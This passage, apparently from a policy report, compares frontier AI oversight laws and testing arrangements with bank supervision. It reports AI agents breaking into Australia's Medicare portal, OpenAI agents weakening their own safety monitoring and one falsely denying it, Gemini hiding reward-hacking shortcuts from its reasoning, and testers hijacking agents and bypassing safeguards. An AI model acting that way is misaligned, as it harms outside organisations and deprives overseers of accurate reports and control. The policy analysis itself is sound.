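| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
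| Internal deployment | Covered by the framework and by regular summaries to the state | Same | Unclear if the model never reaches the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

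In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard.

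For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million. A large company could treat the American penalties as a minor expense, although a court could find several violations and bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

The American laws are stricter than the European rules on internal deployment. European duties apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before then. A developer could use a powerful model in-house for months without clearly falling under the Act. California requires regular summaries about such use, although the developer does the assessment and the public does not see the summaries.

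### Frameworks that developers write themselves

SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, but sets no maximum level of risk and prescribes no test. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its framework, fails to publish it, misses an incident report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A State Assembly committee, analysing the bill before it passed, called it a "very light-touch approach".

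Making a promise binding still matters. A developer can rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, so it cannot hide a dropped commitment for long. But the law also gives developers a reason to be vague. The attorney general can catch a company skipping a named test it promised to run before every release, while a promise of "appropriate" testing contains almost nothing a court could enforce.

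This problem arose in an early dispute over the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards for such models in case they acted against their developer's intentions. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written and was accused of breaking. As far as is publicly known, no court or regulator has decided who was right.

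New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in 2025 applied a standard to the danger itself, barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban. Developers now have a much clearer idea of what they must publish, but the law no longer addresses how safe a model must be.

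Someone also has to check whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group's description of the law is still accurate, because the law gives nobody a routine right to inspect.

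Illinois partly fills this gap. Its auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and they must assess the company's internal controls. Developers must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. However, the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

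European law depends less on rules that companies write for themselves. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is a standard that applies whatever a company's framework contains. The Commission's AI Office, which also deals with developers informally, can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers allow some supervision, though officials would normally use them in response to a concern rather than day to day.

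### New York's choice of a financial regulator

New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department knows how to run examinations and protect confidential files. It was also the state supervisor of Signature Bank when it failed in 2023, the kind of failure an AI supervisor would most want to avoid.

The office has fewer powers than its location might suggest. It can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It also receives developers' ownership details and incident reports. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that the office and the attorney general will enforce different provisions, and that the office may accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting.

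These are mainly the powers of an agency that writes rules and collects filings, and they fall well short of a bank examiner's. The office could use its rulemaking to ask for more detailed reports. If it tried to create a general right of inspection by rule, a developer would probably argue in court that the legislature had never granted one.

The office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster notes. This partly corrects the one-sided feedback that Tarullo describes in banking. An organisation attacked by an AI agent could use this channel if it knew about the attack.

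### Testing the incident rules against 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

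SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force at the time, and the breach would probably not have triggered its reporting duty. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and the result is death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and the result is death or bodily injury
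- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

No one is reported to have been hurt in the Medicare breach, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent intruded on someone else's computers rather than deceiving OpenAI, so the 15-day deadline would not have started. New York's deadline is shorter, but its definition is essentially the same, so that deadline would not have started either.

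The European definition of a "serious incident" is broader, but the Medicare case still fits it badly. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A data breach could fall into the last category, since privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. But a breach of Australian records would not normally infringe EU law, whereas the same intrusion into a French health portal might. The code of practice has a separate provision for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. A signatory might therefore have had to report this breach under the code, though it would have been debatable whether the breach was serious, given how minor its effects were.

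Two later incidents come closer to the American definition. In October, OpenAI said that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Subverting a developer's monitoring through deception is the fourth kind of incident on California's list, but it counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk increased enough, and outsiders can question that judgement only if the developer tells them what happened.

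One reason to define incidents narrowly is that a small office could miss the important reports if it received one for every odd thing an agent did, just as minor notices about technology crowded the list at Silicon Valley Bank. But a duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be easy to understand and would have covered the Medicare breach. Legislators could also require the developer to tell the victim. Ordinary data-breach laws usually leave reporting to the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the breach.

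Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies and from journalists. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes similar disclosures by Anthropic and Google, and reports that OpenAI's agents had also reached US government websites.

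The official record contains much less. California keeps incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet count the reports or compare them with the companies' announcements. In Europe, regulators have been able to fine developers for only four months, so a completed case would be surprising.

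The best-known legal actions rely on older, more general laws. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Both actions suggest that officials who wanted to act quickly found broad standards more useful than the new rules, though most states had no frontier AI law to use.

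### Why compute thresholds age

A threshold based on training computation is practical because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts and a regulator can prove it in court. For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using one as a first filter for identifying models worth examining, but not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens needs about

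6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just below the American threshold. With 42 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.01 × 10^26, just above it. The second model would hardly be more dangerous, much as a 366-day credit line is hardly riskier than a 364-day one. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, which makes the threshold harder to avoid, but a developer that wanted to stay below it could plan for that.

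Progress in training methods is a bigger problem for training thresholds than deliberate avoidance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need only about 3 × 10^25 by December 2026, and a tenth of the original amount about 27 months after the signing. Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and training thresholds don't count that computation.

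The law still covers the biggest companies because they continue to train models above the threshold, so they must keep their frameworks. But a covered company could release a smaller model of similar ability without a transparency report, and a newcomer could match last year's best models without being covered.

The revenue test would also let a well-funded start-up escape most of California's duties if it trained a very powerful model before selling anything. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would address this gap by adding a spending test, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

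Another option is to define frontier models by what they can do. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia took this approach in his proposed Secure AI Act of July 2026, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. A definition based on capability would not go out of date as training became cheaper. But a developer often cannot know what a model can do until after training, and it might dispute the test results. Deciding whether a model met the definition would also take more judgement than applying a numerical threshold, which is easy to prove.

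It therefore matters who can change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Yearly reviews and weekly releases

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems independently. At that rate, Google would release about seven models between quarterly summaries and about 30 between annual reviews of its framework. Some of these would be variants of one another, so the risks would change less often than these numbers suggest. Still, Google could easily release a model that makes a review necessary before the next annual review takes place.

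Duties tied to an event keep pace better. A developer must produce a transparency report with each new frontier model, and incident-reporting deadlines run from discovery. But frequent reports tend to become standard text, much as Kleymenova and Tomy found with published bank enforcement orders. A regulator that received 30 similar reports a year from one company would need a way to find the few sentences that had changed.

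### Google's hidden shortcuts

A measure can also improve while the problem it tracks gets harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that pass a test without doing the intended work. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

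If a law had required developers to report how often their models' reasoning revealed shortcuts, Google could have reported a large improvement in good faith just as the reasoning was becoming a worse guide to what the model did. Like the Dallas thrifts' reported capital, the figure would have been misleading, though in Google's case by accident. If regulators rewarded a low number, some developers might introduce the same penalty on purpose.

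An examiner might not have done better. Google found the problem itself, and could measure unmentioned shortcuts only by comparing the model's reasoning with its actions. An examiner who read only the reasoning would also have been reassured. The case is a good argument against writing a single safety measure into law, and it suggests that any overseer, whether an inspector or an examiner, should ask for a second measure that the developer has not trained the model to satisfy.

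### What public duties make possible

Despite these weaknesses, written duties have given outsiders a standard to check developers against. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI had to publish its framework and follow it. The group could not have compared the release with an examiner's confidential letter. Even OpenAI's defence showed the public which sentence was ambiguous, so anyone could ask the company to rewrite it.

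Public duties also treat competitors more equally. Every large developer in California has the same deadlines and must publish the same kinds of document, and each can read what its rivals have promised. One company's framework may still be far stricter than another's, but the difference is visible, and a legislator who wants a common minimum can start with the strictest commitments that companies have already accepted.

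The third benefit is a basis for legal action. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so a private victim cannot sue under it, but a published promise may still serve as evidence in another lawsuit, such as one for negligence or misleading customers. SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public, whereas Carmen Segarra could rely only on guidance in her claim against the New York Fed. This protection could matter at a company such as OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing.

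### The federal bill that the Senate blocked

On 29 September 2026 Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had the support of Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. Their bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them publicly (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

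A single objection does not show how a vote would have gone, but the prospects were poor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that talks between the parties had already stalled. Later that day, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

Federal proposals differ most in what the government could do with the information it received. Under Warner's earlier Secure AI Act, according to King & Spalding, developers would have to give officials access to their models but would not need approval to release them or have to fix problems officials found. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, has the broader stated purpose of providing for federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. It would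 give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and three of its four reporting triggers would not require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That would remove the main obstacle to reporting a case like the Medicare breach. The same commentary criticizes the bill, however, for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

Legislators have proposed firmer rules where they can specify the harm. In July the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced a separate bill that would set up testing of AI models and bar federal agencies from buying any system capable of producing child sexual abuse material. That prohibition works as a fixed rule because everyone agrees on what it forbids, but there is no comparable agreement on how much risk of a cyberattack or a loss of control is acceptable.

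In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies, and for independent examination of models before any deployment, internal or external. The second request goes further than the bill that Cruz blocked, which applied before public release. Several of the 2026 intrusions happened while companies were testing their models, so a review just before release could have come too late to prevent them.

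## Frontier AI under negotiated oversight: testing agreements, audits and release decisions

Governments already examine some frontier models before the public can use them, although in the United States and Britain this mostly depends on the developer's consent. These arrangements are closer to supervisory dialogue than anything in US state laws, because officials and companies settle most questions in private, one model at a time. The European Union and China can compel developers to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government also compelled cooperation, using a law written to govern exports.

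### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, has similar arrangements. Neither body can require a developer to hand over a model, change it or delay its launch.

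Voluntary agreements can still give testers extensive access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models that would not refuse harmful requests. It also said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with another technique and could take over the agent's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise a success, said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Banks usually take far longer to resolve examiners' notices, though a software flaw is much easier to fix than a bank's risk management.

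The public learns only what the testers and developers decide to publish. In November 2024 the two institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the model went on sale. They reported that the US testers had bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). No law had required the reports, so officials could stop them without changing the law.

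CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that its head, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, with no public explanation. A new head of CAISI inherits agreements that developers may choose not to continue, whereas a new head of a New York Fed bank team inherits established methods and a legal right to information.

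### Structured dialogue in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it formally demands documents or access to a model, and before the Commission orders the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. In a dialogue about access, officials can ask how the developer tests its models and what safeguards it uses.

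If officials are not satisfied with the answers, they can use their formal powers to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Their access can extend to source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine.

A dialogue about reducing a risk can also end in a settlement. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These commitments resemble the plan that a US bank writes in reply to a "matter requiring attention", but they have more legal force.

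The enforcement powers behind these dialogues took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had promised to spend the preceding year helping companies that signed the code of practice but fell short of it to comply, and to treat them as acting in good faith. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the AI Office has used structured dialogue since August, because the Act does not require it to announce a dialogue and officials must protect the confidential information they obtain. An absence of announced cases is therefore weak evidence about whether officials are finding problems or pressing developers to fix them.

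### China's filing process

China requires developers to undergo a review before launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the developer must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Developers generally treat this process as a licence, although it is called a filing.

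The developer submits its assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A local office of the regulator reviews the application, then passes it to the national office. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks. For example, the model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer.

Officials also test the model themselves, and companies can still be left guessing why they failed, even though the pass marks are published. In 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the regulator had sent a team to carry out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed for unclear reasons, asked its competitors what might have gone wrong, and passed on the second attempt after months of work.

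The Chinese regulator publishes a list of services that have completed the process, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. It does not publish their test results or the names of services that failed. It can also order a company to suspend a service. The process shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch, but its tests concentrate on political and other prohibited content. Checking whether a model refuses a list of questions is much easier than finding out whether it can attack a power grid. The process also exempts models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public.

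### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order did not let officials approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days is a long time in this industry, since at the pace of Google's releases that autumn, a company would have two or three models under review at once.

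Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Because the company could not check its users' nationalities immediately, it shut off both models for everyone.

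Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is how a trade restriction led to a nationwide recall. But export law is a poor substitute for a safety law because it gives officials no routine right to inspect a developer. As the legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes, it also generally does not cover software that anyone can freely obtain, so it would largely not apply to a developer that published its model's weights.

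The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities in the Amazon report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Officials may have had other evidence they did not share.

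Weeks of private negotiation followed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company addressed their concerns. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

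Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, assign staff to help its evaluators, supply computing power for their research and report serious ways to bypass the company's safeguards. These promises could make CAISI's tests much better, but they could also make the testers more dependent on the company, which would provide much of the equipment and expertise they use to judge it.

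Advance testing did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It also says CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, Commerce ordered the withdrawal of a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

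The episode supports one argument for discretion, because officials acted within three days on a danger that no existing rule addressed. California's SB 53 would not have let them stop the release. But Anthropic could have started work on a filter immediately if officials had sent a letter describing the technique as specifically as US bank examiners must now describe a deficiency.

### Who could use GPT-5.6

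On 24 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy.

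About 20 companies received access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month but had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, so officials were asking for more caution than the company's written commitments required. Examiners can ask for that extra caution, but a law that enforces a developer's own framework cannot require it.

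OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the procedure as sending names to the government and receiving feedback. The difference between feedback and approval may not have mattered much to a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, gave the wider release date as 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

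### Were the criteria unspecified?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The evidence that the criteria are unspecified is stronger than the evidence that releases are regularly prevented.

In June there were no published criteria. Anthropic received an order without detailed reasons, and OpenAI still did not know what officials would require after a month of meetings. The executive order called for a classified process to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported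 that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Officials may therefore have had criteria by the autumn without disclosing them. They can reasonably keep the exact tests secret so that companies cannot game them, but this reason does not justify hiding which kinds of danger can delay a release, how long a decision should take or how a company can appeal.

Public evidence firmly supports only two cases in which the government prevented wide release of a developer's models. Commerce withdrew Anthropic's models after they had been released, and OpenAI narrowed a launch at the government's request. Both companies' models were widely available within three weeks. Google's rapid releases that autumn also suggest that the government was not blocking releases generally, although officials could have delayed any of them before release.

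Events after June are harder to establish. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited unnamed people who said future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". But Lutnick had publicly described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A company that postpones a model after a call from an official may never disclose the delay, so outsiders cannot count how often this happens.

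The secrecy also makes it impossible to judge whether the government treated the two companies fairly. It issued a binding order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI, over similar fears about cyberattacks. It may have treated them differently because of the Amazon report, because Anthropic had already released its models, or out of favouritism. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, criticised the government's approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

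### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the President and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

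- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three

The text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

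Each company hires its own auditor, and will presumably choose and pay it, since the announced terms do not provide for anyone else to do so. This would give auditors the same incentive to please clients that credit rating agencies had before 2008. An auditor of AI developers would have even fewer potential clients, and losing one could cost it a large share of its income.

Another difficulty is that companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, though an auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. The standards will also be internal to each company, so six auditors may each check a different set of promises. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common practices, which might eventually narrow the differences.

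Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the accord, their reports go to the company's board, and no one has to publish them or send them to the government. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits with published summaries.

A company that breaks the accord faces no specified penalty. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the arrangement as formal self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If a large developer wrote the accord's promises into its published safety framework and then broke them, California's attorney general could still seek a penalty. The administration could also pressure a company informally, as OpenAI's experience in June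 suggests.

### What unpublished evidence told METR

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has already done something close to an external audit. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic let METR see material omitted from the public version.

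METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. As models become more capable, METR's main reason for reassurance is likely to weaken.

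The unpublished examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence for one premise of supervision, that someone with access to a company's private records can reach a different judgement from someone who reads only its publications. It is also more informative than the similar finding about bank ratings, because METR explained in which direction the private evidence changed its judgement. Still, this is one review of one company, and readers cannot check the examples.

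The review also shows how much a voluntary arrangement depends on the developer. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting scrutiny and accepting publication of an unflattering result. METR could not have compelled a less confident company to do the same, nor could it order Anthropic to improve its monitoring. A bank examiner who reached the same conclusion could have demanded a correction by a certain date, but the public would probably never have heard about the finding.

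### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

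These demands give federal officials the kind of access that CAISI has to negotiate, but the FTC is using it to investigate whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A model could endanger the public even if its developer had been entirely honest with customers. An investigation also encourages a company to have lawyers review every answer, while an examiner hopes managers will speak freely. The findings normally stay private unless the FTC brings a case or reaches a settlement.

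The FTC's power under Section 6(b) of its founding statute comes closer to supervision. It lets the agency order companies to file special reports even when it does not suspect a breach. In 2025 the agency used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested chatbots that act as companions. In principle it could ask frontier developers about internal deployment in the same way, but these studies often take years and would not give officials a continuous view.

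### The missing parts of bank supervision

The table compares these arrangements with bank examination in the United States.

| Overseer | What it can see | If the company refuses | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Any document, and staff at every level, throughout the year | Poor ratings, formal orders and fines | Most formal orders, but not ratings or notices |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Models and safeguards that developers agree to share | No penalty | Reports that officials choose to release |
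| EU AI Office | Documents and models, after a dialogue or a formal demand | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No duty to announce a dialogue |
| China's internet regulator | The developer's assessment and the model's answers | No lawful public launch | A list of services that have completed filing |
| Auditors under the Accord | What the company that hires them provides | No specified penalty | No duty to publish |
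| FTC | Documents and testimony relevant to an investigation | A court can order compliance | Usually little before a case or settlement |

The American officials who most need legal access to frontier AI developers' information lack it. The FTC can demand documents, but the specialists who understand frontier models work at CAISI, which can only ask for access. The federal government once required developers to report safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information for national defence. President Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office in 2025.

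None of these arrangements provides the continuous oversight that banks receive. Testers examine a model around its release, and China's regulator reviews a service before its launch. Several of the intrusions in 2026 happened during companies' own tests, when outside overseers may not have been watching. Anthropic's promise to assign staff to government evaluators could make oversight more continuous, but it covers testing periods before release and depends on the company's continued goodwill.

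American officials also lack moderate sanctions. In June they could either make a request that OpenAI was legally free to refuse or issue an order that took a product away from all its users. The Comptroller of the Currency faced a similar choice before 1966 and sometimes chose not to close banks, but Commerce went ahead with its order against Anthropic. A power to require a specific fix within two weeks, with limits on risky uses in the meantime, might have achieved the same result without cutting off every customer. The EU's power to make a developer's commitments binding comes closest to such a power.

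The overseers with the most power to stop a release are the least independent. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the task force overseeing the accord is led by the director of national intelligence and includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. Lutnick, a member of the President's cabinet, took part in the negotiations over Fable 5. The British institute is part of a department that also promotes the technology industry, and the Commission regulates AI while also wanting more of it built in Europe. METR has said that it takes no funding from AI companies and can publish conclusions that a developer dislikes, but it cannot make the developer act on them.

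## Proposed designs that combine rules with standing examiners

Most proposals for permanent oversight of frontier AI would give examiners a legal right to inspect developers, which American testers now lack, and would write down at least part of what the examiners enforce. The proposals differ mainly in who employs the examiners and who can stop a model.

### A ban on training without supervision

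Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The ban is a fixed rule, but supervisors would use judgement for nearly everything in the supervision that follows. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could then ask for more information about anything that worried them.

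At first, supervisors would mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to it or reverse it, and in extreme cases revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger releases so that safety-critical institutions had time to prepare, much as officials did informally with GPT-5.6. The ban would make these powers hard to resist, because a developer that refused to cooperate would lose its permission to train.

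### What the examiners would look at

Examiners cannot read everything a developer produces, so they would monitor the developer lightly all year and occasionally examine it in depth, as bank supervisors do with banks. The monitoring could include automatic feeds from the developer's own monitoring systems. If something looked wrong, examiners could investigate further, for example by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result.

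A reasonable principle is that examiners may see any evidence that the company's safety team relies on or ought to rely on. That could include:

- models' written reasoning
- logs of what models did, with customers' identities removed
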